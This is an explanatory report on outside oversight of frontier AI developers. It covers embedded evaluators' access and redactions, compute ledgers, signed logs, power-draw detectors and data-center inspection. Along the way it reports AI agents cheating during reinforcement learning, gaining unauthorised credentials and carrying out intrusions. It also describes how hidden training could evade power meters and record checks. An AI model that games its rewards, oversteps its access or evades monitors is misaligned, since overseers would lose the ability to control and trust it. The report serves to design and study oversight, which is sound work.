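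Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, under which it would set up a dedicated business group and train about 30,000 staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic says evaluators must be independent of the developer, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the examples of not holding its shares and not receiving funding from it. A sales partnership is neither, so Faculty may well qualify. But Accenture benefits when its clients trust Claude, while Faculty's job is to look for reasons not to. METR has a weaker tie to AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, but it accepts free use of their models.

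### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, the day California sued the company. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different job.

METR's main task is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from the run's checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment in which METR would test the company's monitors. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, when METR wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to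 that of an employee studying similar questions.

Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its staff will analyze training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn.

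Goodfire's role looks the least like oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks it resembles contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which he counts in the firm's favor. He is glad the program exists and considers all four of OpenAI's choices credible, but notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and left out Altman's September 12 pledge, which had promised much more.

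### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors.

Apollo's team will test four claims: that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One public report will cover the claim about training and another the remaining three. Each will set out Apollo's methods, its conclusions, and any questions it could not assess.

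Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with available reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. By comparing the reasoning with the rewards, an outsider could find out whether the scoring had encouraged bad behavior, as it encouraged cheating in the run that OpenAI reviewed.

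The access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo would have no right to examine a problem that arose in a run the agreement did not cover. ExploitGym was a routine cybersecurity test before July, and an agreement drawn up in June around a few models and four claims might easily have left it out.

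Contact with employees is more restricted. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Workers at a nuclear plant can take a safety allegation straight to the resident inspector, but an OpenAI engineer whose managers had dismissed a concern could not take it to Apollo without the company learning of it.

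Apollo cannot freely publish even what it learns in approved conversations. It must either get a formal attestation from OpenAI that the information is correct or establish the fact independently. The rule has some merit, since employees misremember and speculate, and a researcher chatting over lunch may not expect to appear in a public report. But it also lets OpenAI withhold evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as who objected to a training decision and why the objection was ignored. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, however, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

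OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain what difference the removals made. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on September 29, seven weeks before the November agreement, argued that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's. It gave two reasons. Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself. The agreement meets the first concern fairly well, because Apollo can look at checkpoints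 from the middle of training. It does less for the second, because norms are hard to study through a list of approved contacts. Apollo described the pilot as an ambitious first step toward broader access.

### The missing chat access and the dismissed staff

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's program concerns assessors' lack of access to Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots." Her comments appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story from Boise State Public Radio.

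OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things assessors have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

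Ahmad's description and Von Arx's complaint can both be right. A team testing whether training rewarded subversion needs checkpoints and rewards far more than it needs chat. But that team wouldn't see how the company makes its decisions, which is what Leicht wanted outsiders in the chat channels to see. It would also miss problems that nobody thought to write into the agreement.

Doubts grew after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge had been "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

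The NPR story does not give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals or suggest that the three lost their jobs for talking to evaluators. OpenAI says the program's list of approved employees is a starting point and assessors can ask for more. The former employees see the list as evidence that the company has broken its word.

Either way, evaluators lost Korbak's knowledge of what the investigators had asked for in the summer and where to find it, which a replacement would have to learn. Other employees may also have become more cautious about approaching outside assessors after a colleague who had worked closely with evaluators was fired, whether or not that caution was justified.

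### METR's separate report on Anthropic's research speed

On November 5 METR published an assessment, based on work inside Anthropic, of how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its commitments on safe scaling, said the work began well before the embedded program and is separate from it. The assessment and the program overlapped in October, but their terms differ, so the November report is not evidence of how the embedded program is working.

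METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about 28 person-weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 person-days on site at OpenAI.

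METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

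METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. With much less confidence, it guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

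An outsider could not have made the same estimate from public information. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with a model called Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it included new models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from the public models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

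Readers cannot check much of this, however. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement for this project let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR states at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

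The redactions are most damaging on the question of whether Anthropic's progress will slow. METR saw no convincing sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would slow Anthropic within twelve months, but its view changed during the assessment and it was not confident. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge why METR was unsure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that much of the evidence was ambiguous even to the people who could see all of it, and that members of METR's team disagreed.

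McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them, arguing that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. The safety argument is serious, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. The company was preparing to sell its shares to the public at the time, and an outsider can't tell how much weight each reason had.

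A companion review gives the clearest example of what inside access adds. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

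In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Without the private version, nobody outside Anthropic could have seen how close the estimate was to the threshold.

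### The terms side by side

| Evaluator and host | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four developers | February 16 to March 16 | Strongest internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information each company supplied | No company approval of the public report, but each cleared its own information and could leave silently |
| METR, Anthropic, research speed | About 2.5 full-time staff, August 12 to October 29 | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
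| METR, Anthropic, embedded | Six people, announced October 15 | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, Anthropic | Narrow review | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo, OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, checkpoints, training records; staff OpenAI has approved; no Slack | OpenAI can redact evidence; attestation needed for what staff said |
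| METR, OpenAI | Two planned assessments | One large training run and its monitoring records; no Slack | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, OpenAI | Not announced | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers; no Slack | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | Not announced | Model internals during training; no Slack | Some findings, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

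Several of these limits exist only because the developer could have refused the whole arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and OpenAI set different terms for each of its four. It could exclude a training run or a researcher without giving a reason that anyone could test. A statute could let an official choose the files and interviewees, and could protect employees who talk to the official. Nobody would then need the company's attestation before using what an employee had said. The FRONTIER Act would already give its private verifiers unredacted records on request. An official would also have less reason to soften a report to get invited back, though regulators have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies they oversee.

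Other limits would still apply to a resident official. A government would also have to protect trade secrets, including the cause of Anthropic's speedup if publishing it would help rivals go faster. The public would then have to trust the official's judgment, much as it now has to trust METR's. But an official could act on the evidence without publishing it, for example by delaying a training run, while METR can do little except publish. Customer data and legally privileged documents would also need protection, although a legislature could decide how much.

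Legal power would not make the material easier to understand, either. The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had so many transcripts that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and interviewed its researchers, and still put the speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3. An official with a subpoena would have had to interpret the same data. It is uncertain whether six people are enough for such work, with or without legal power.

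## Remote read access to training records compared with a desk in the building

If a law gave an official the access that METR and Apollo had to negotiate, the official could use much of it just as well from another city. A read-only login lets an official open records but not change them, start a job or delete a file, so someone who stole the password would get information but no control over a training run. Such a login could replace a desk at the developer only if the records contain the information the official needs and the official can trust records that the developer itself keeps.

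### Seven streams of records

A developer's systems automatically produce records as people and agents use them. The table lists the records that matter most to an overseer. The scheduler in the first row is the software that assigns chips to waiting jobs.

| Stream | Typical contents | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler logs | Who started a job, with which code, on how many chips, for how long | Which training runs and tests are under way? | What the model learned or did |
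| Chip use | How busy each chip is and how much power it draws | Are chips working when the scheduler lists no job? | The purpose of the work |
| Checkpoint records | When each copy of the weights appeared, where it is, who opened it | How many copies exist, and who could have taken one? | Copies outside the storage system |
| Evaluation results | Scores, test settings, transcripts | Is a dangerous ability growing from one checkpoint to the next? | Tests that nobody ran |
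| Misbehavior alerts | What a monitor flagged, who responded and when | Does the developer act on its own warnings? | Activity that has no monitor |
| Code changes | Edits to training, scoring and monitoring code, with author and reviewer | Who changed the scoring, and did anyone weaken a monitor? | The reason, unless the author wrote it down |
| Internal chat | Staff discussion | Who knew about a problem, and who disagreed? | What people say aloud |

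Training records are more useful when an overseer can compare them. A checkpoint that no job in the scheduler's log could have produced needs an explanation, and so does a fall in alerts the day after someone edits the monitoring code. An overseer can write a program to make these comparisons every hour, which a resident could not do by walking around the building.

Chat is the least dependable of the seven because people who know that an official reads a channel will take difficult conversations elsewhere, as Leicht predicted. They will do this whether the official works in the building or remotely.

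### The compute ledger

Records of chip use come closest to ordinary accounting, because a developer has a countable number of chips and each can run for at most 24 hours a day. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is an Oxford report on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. It explains that proving no secret project exists is very hard, but that when chip time is finite, every hour a company can account for shrinks the largest project it could be hiding.

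An overseer could build the ledger as follows, here with illustrative figures.

1. Count the developer's chips, including rented ones, and multiply by the hours in the period. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days.
2. Add up the chip-hours of every job in the scheduler's log. Say they come to 66 million.
3. Subtract. The remainder is 6 million chip-hours, about 8% of capacity, and the developer has to explain it. Broken machines, crashed jobs and gaps between jobs will account for some of it, and the chip-use records should show those chips idle.
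4. Convert whatever nobody can explain into computing work. If that is the whole 6 million, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 35% of that on average, the hidden work could come to 6,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35, or about 7.6 × 10^24 operations.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the training of PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, at 2.56 × 10^24 operations. The unexplained hours could therefore have trained PaLM almost three times, but they fall well short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, which a gap of this size would take more than thirteen months to reach. This is only partly reassuring, because Shavit points out that further training of an existing large model can cause serious harm while using too little computation for his monitoring scheme to catch.

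The 35% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organization RAND, chips may achieve from under 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work, and training runs commonly reach about 50%. At 50% the missing hours would supply 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and at 90% they would supply 1.9 × 10^25. An overseer would do better to report the range than a single number.

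When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider keeps its own record of their use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers do the same multiplication for their large customers and check the total against the hours they billed. A provider that undercounts hours loses money, so its invoices are a good test of the developer's log.

Neither the invoices nor the log would expose padding, where a developer logs a real job but overstates how long it took. Baker and colleagues address this by estimating how long the job should have taken. Suppose the log lists 20 million chip-hours for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. At 50% of peak, one chip does 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needed only about 16.7 million chip-hours, and the other 3.3 million go back into the remainder. An honest developer with inefficient code would look guilty under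 this test, so Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on speeds that engineers achieve in practice, and even helping the developer reach them.

A balanced ledger does not show what happens inside the jobs it lists. It would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running inside a test that OpenAI had started. It also would not reveal the theft of a checkpoint, which takes almost no computing. None of the known incidents of 2026 involved a secret training run. The ledger would be most useful if the government ordered a developer to stop training, as the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act, and needed to check whether the developer had complied.

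### Records that the developer writes

All seven streams come from systems that the developer runs, and its staff choose what those systems cover. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such records harder to fake, mostly for treaties between rival states. A domestic regulator can accept weaker technology because a court can punish a company for false records. But fines do not deter AI agents, so even an honest developer needs records that its models can't rewrite.

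Signed logs are the simplest remedy. Software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does, and signs it with a secret key. If each entry also contains the hash of the one before, nobody can remove a line from the middle unnoticed. The developer can keep the confidential entries and send the overseer only the hashes as the software produces them. An entry edited later will no longer match its hash. The mathematics is mature, and Harack and colleagues note that the internet already depends on cryptographic checks. But a signature shows only that an entry has not changed since someone signed it. The entry may have been false from the start, and an agent that obtains the key can sign anything. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents gained access to other credentials in July.

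Shavit proposes that the chips keep the record. Firmware (the low-level software inside a chip) pauses the chip at random moments and saves a hash of the part of the model's weights then in its memory. The random timing stops the developer from swapping in harmless weights beforehand. The chip also provides attestation, a signed statement of which firmware it is running. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. When an overseer finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that would have led to those weights. A developer that can't do so has trained a model it did not declare.

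Nobody has built this system yet. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a November preprint, still lists attested monitoring firmware among the things that "do not yet exist." Baker and colleagues describe an open-source version of a more limited tool, a certificate in which a chip confirms that particular code and data produced a particular model. They doubt that today's AI chips are secure enough for an overseer to rely on. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features, and hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

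Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful about the technology already on sale. Nvidia's recent chips support confidential computing, which lets a program work on data that other users of the machine cannot see. Harack thinks this is probably good enough to begin checking commercial models, though he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The two views differ mainly over who is likely to cheat. A US agency supervising a US company can accept Harack's standard for most purposes, but it would need the stricter one if it feared that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the machines.

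### Repeating the work and measuring the current

An overseer can test whether a training record is true by re-running part of the training. It picks two neighboring checkpoints at random, takes the data and settings that supposedly led from one to the other, and repeats that stretch on chips it trusts to see whether it gets nearly the same weights. Only a sample needs repeating, which limits the computing required.

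Baker and colleagues describe several ways a developer could cheat, such as joining up the records of unrelated runs or writing training code that loads weights computed earlier. An overseer can block some of these by requiring the developer to use the data in a verifiably random order. That defense does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data as it goes, and OpenAI's models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think that checking how the model generated the data might work instead. They also say that researchers had tested these methods only in limited experiments by 2025. Chips introduce small random differences, so the overseer also needs to know how close a match to accept.

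Sensors outside the chip produce a record that never passes through the developer's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned only the patterns of permitted work, when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 training sessions he hid among permitted work on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors, which learned from labeled examples, identified training with 97% or 98% accuracy, but the detection rate of one fell to 43% against a disguise it had not seen.

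Kimpson's method depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The overseer would therefore need to control what the chip runs during that recording, at least briefly. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of chips at once, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

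Measuring how much work a chip did is harder than recognizing the kind of work. Kimpson and colleagues treat a chip's power draw as the energy per operation multiplied by the operations per second, plus overhead such as cooling. A meter measures only the total. The operator can change the energy per operation, for example by using lower-precision numbers, so many low-energy operations can draw the same power as fewer high-energy ones.

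Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, researchers calculated that, in the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule they designed to fool the meter hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the most restrictions, such as letting the overseer repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions, the figure fell to 0.059. For the 100,000 chips in the ledger example, 0.059 of a month's capacity is about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, twice the unexplained remainder. Power meters could support a ledger, but they are too imprecise to replace it.

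Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. As of late 2026, signed logs and checks against invoices are the verification methods an agency could use without waiting for new hardware.

### Too much to read

A developer could honestly hand over every record and still overwhelm its overseer with data. Baker and colleagues calculate that one recorder on the links between AI chips or servers would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. They propose taking random samples instead.

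Checking a random sample of chips works well for detecting large violations. Suppose a rule forbids training beyond 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and a developer with 100,000 chips trains a model to twice that. Finishing the forbidden half in 30 days takes at least 3,800 chips at full speed, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, as Shavit assumes, about 95% of those chips will hold one from that month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and checking 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.964^63 ≈ 0.9). For a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold, Shavit's figure falls to about 60 chips a year. An agency could check that many if the snapshot firmware existed.

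Sampling is almost useless for finding a single bad event. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion among billions of agent runs, and an overseer who read a random million of them would have had less than one chance in a thousand of seeing it. To find such a run, an overseer needs an alert from the developer's own monitors. AI tools can read more than people can, but the researchers who used them on the Hugging Face transcripts found the tools' work unreliable.

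Kimpson checked whether the current detector had silently failed by feeding it work he knew to be training and looking for an alarm. An overseer could similarly run a transcript containing known misbehavior through a developer's monitors, without telling the staff on call, and see whether anyone responded. This would test both the monitors and the staff, and the overseer could do it from anywhere, but it would only cover activities that have a monitor.

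### What a person on the spot adds

Baker and colleagues count employees as a separate source of evidence, alongside chips and sensors. Large projects need many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. An engineer may know facts that contradict a company's declaration without realizing that anyone is hiding anything, so an interviewer can show the engineer the relevant part and ask whether it matches what they have seen. Interviews will become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know about each project. A company can also confine a violation to a few loyal staff.

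Baker and colleagues want these conversations to happen in person because an employer may have access to an employee's laptop or have cameras in the room. They propose holding them away from the company, in a building close to the developer's offices that the overseer secures. The company would have to regularly send employees who work on relevant projects, and every visit would last the same time so that nobody could tell who had reported something. A resident's desk offers much less cover because colleagues can see who stops by, but it still offers more privacy than Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI.

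The chance to ask unplanned questions is a better reason for being in the office. A remote overseer can phone anyone, but usually calls about something in the records, and the person called has time to prepare. Someone who sits in a meeting can ask why a test is missing from the agenda, or notice that two teams describe the same system differently. In this way, a resident might have connected what separate OpenAI teams knew before the Hugging Face attack. No study has counted how often this would help in an ordinary month.

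Matching records to machines also takes a person, but one at the data center, where the chips are, rather than at headquarters. Under Shavit's scheme, an inspector checks the serial number on a sampled chip to confirm that the developer has not secretly resold it. The inspector then reads the stored hashes and looks for damage, since most attacks on a chip's hardware leave physical marks. Baker and colleagues add a search for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, either of which would spoil the sensor readings.

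Confidential computing may weaken Bennett's argument for examining a model's weights at the developer's offices. Harack describes a demonstration by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, in which the parties inspected a program together and ran it on private data from more than one organization, without either side seeing the other's data. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster," a small group of computers that the overseer supplies and secures, while the developer supervises the people using it and limits what data can leave. Both arrangements suit a test that the parties have agreed on in advance. A researcher exploring how a model works decides on each experiment after seeing the last one, and approving a new program every time would be very slow, so that work is still easier at the developer's offices.

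### What presence costs

Harack notes, in favor of software, that people remember what they see. Both sides can inspect software line by line to confirm that it keeps nothing beyond the agreed result. They cannot inspect an official's memory, so a resident could leave with trade secrets without copying a file.

In nuclear arms control, the established way to protect secrets is for the host to escort inspectors everywhere. At an AI lab, an escort would also stop employees from speaking freely to a resident regulator, and hearing from them candidly is a large part of the reason for having one. A government could instead rely on criminal penalties for disclosure and a ban on working for competitors afterwards, though these would not protect the developer from a careless official.

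A remote feed of training records from several developers would also give a thief one place to steal from all of them. To avoid this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision. An official could likewise read digital records on a machine that stays in the developer's building. The most sensitive material, such as full training data, may justify the trip. Job logs and hashes reveal much less, and an agency could reasonably hold them itself.

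Working alongside the people they inspect also affects residents' judgment, which is why the NRC rotates them. A resident at an AI developer would depend on the staff more than a nuclear inspector does, because they would need help understanding a system that changes every few weeks. A remote official would also depend on the staff, but would find it easier to ask awkward questions of people they don't see every day.

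### Which tasks to do from where

Most tasks that must be done in person can be done through visits, several of which would be to places other than the developer's office. Only unplanned questions depend on someone being at the office most days.

| Task | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find unexplained computing | Remote | The ledger is arithmetic on logs and invoices |
| Respond to an urgent alert | Remote | Alerts also come at night and on weekends |
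| Track changes to scoring and monitoring code | Remote | Software can compare every edit |
| Run an agreed test on the weights | Remote, once the parties trust the hardware | The overseer receives only the result |
| Explore a model's internals | On site | The next experiment depends on the last, and the weights stay put |
| Hear an employee's complaint | In person, outside the developer's offices | Colleagues and company devices can reveal who spoke |
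| Confirm that a halt to training is holding | Both | The ledger shows the gap, and inspectors check sampled chips at data centers |
| Find out which tests nobody ran | Both | Results show what exists, and staff know what they skipped |
| Learn why the developer made a decision | Both | Documents suggest the questions, and follow-up works better face to face |

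## Placing overseers at data centers instead of developers' offices

A few checks on an AI developer need a person beside the chips, and the chips are rarely in the developer's offices. A government that wants resident officials could therefore post them at data centers, which resemble nuclear plants more than offices do. A data center stays in one place behind a fence, and its owner can't easily hide how much electricity it uses.

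### Who owns and uses the largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the biggest site as of November. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 came second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came third at 824. Such a site is a group of neighboring buildings full of servers, each holding several AI chips, with network links fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job.

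Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, makes these estimates without access to the sites, using satellite images, permits and company statements. When it doesn't know which chips a site contains, it may infer the power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the time, the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's real capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. An official who could read the meters and count the racks would get a much more accurate figure.

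Developers get their computing in several ways. Google builds data centers for its own products, while Anthropic works closely with Amazon, and OpenAI with Microsoft. Quartz (2026) describes Stargate, OpenAI's building program, as a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank, with about seven gigawatts planned. A developer may also rent from a rival. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Some developers share sites, as at Microsoft's linked Fairwater data centers, which TechInformed says serve OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI research team and its Copilot products.

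An official who went to one of these data centers might therefore deal with a landlord, a cloud operator and a developer, and only the developer knows what the chips are being used for.

### What the site and the operator can show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud operators as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as governments use banks to look for money laundering. Operators would protect the machines, keep records of who uses them, check what large customers claim to be doing, and cut off customers who break the rules. They already record most of the information this requires because they need it for billing and maintenance.

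| Question | Official at the site | Cloud operator's records | Developer's records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there, and of what type? | Yes, by counting and checking serial numbers | Yes | Yes |
| How much power do they draw? | Yes, from meters | Yes, often for each server | Sometimes |
| Which chips can work together? | Partly, by following cables | Yes | Yes |
| Which customer has which machines? | No | Yes, but not always who the customer is working for | Only for its own machines |
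| How long does a large job run? | Roughly, from changes in power | Closely | Exactly |
| Is the job training a model or running one? | Rarely | Usually, if nobody is disguising it | Yes |
| What data and scoring does it use? | No | No | Yes |
| What did the tests find, and who decided to go on? | No | No | Yes, though some of it only from staff |

An official walking through a data center learns much less than the operator's computers record, and mostly confirms that those records describe real machines. The official can also check the physical security that protects the model weights by testing locks and cameras and asking how the operator vets the technicians who service the machines. Heim and colleagues think that good security by the operator and good practice by its customers can keep out most opportunistic thieves, but are almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state.

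The records are good for measuring how much computing a customer uses, which the ledger of chip-hours requires, but less reliable for identifying the kind of work. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Software trained on records from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean a false report to a regulator.

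They would have the customer declare what a large job is for and the operator check that the machines behave accordingly, with a closer look at doubtful cases. This works best with customers who aren't trying to hide anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April review, found that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Kimpson's current probe caught five kinds of disguised training, but on a single chip.

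Operators design their services so that they normally can't inspect a customer's code, data or settings. They can't tell whether a developer trained on data about dangerous viruses or ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let developers prove such things without revealing anything else, but operators can't demand that proof today.

Declarations might have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because operators meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters. If OpenAI had declared its ExploitGym tests to a cloud operator as closed, the operator could have asked in late May why the tests were exchanging data with the internet. Nobody has tried this, and it would fail if the agents' traffic left through a shared service that had a legitimate connection.

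### Linked sites, mixed work and shared machines

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, and GeekWire reports that a fiber-optic network lets them operate as one system. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs calls it "a network of sites supporting that one job." An official posted in Wisconsin would see only part of the job. Because Microsoft runs both sites and can see the whole job, a regulator would do better to get its records than to post a second official in Atlanta.

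Splitting a run between companies is harder to detect because no operator has the whole record. Suppose a developer did a quarter of a run of 10^26 operations at each of four cloud companies, moving a checkpoint from one to the next. No company would see a total near the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but each would see a customer keep 100,000 chips busy for more than eight days (at 10^15 operations a second per chip and 35% efficiency), which very few customers do. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to measure the rate of computing as well as the total, and to report both in a standard form so that a regulator can add the pieces together.
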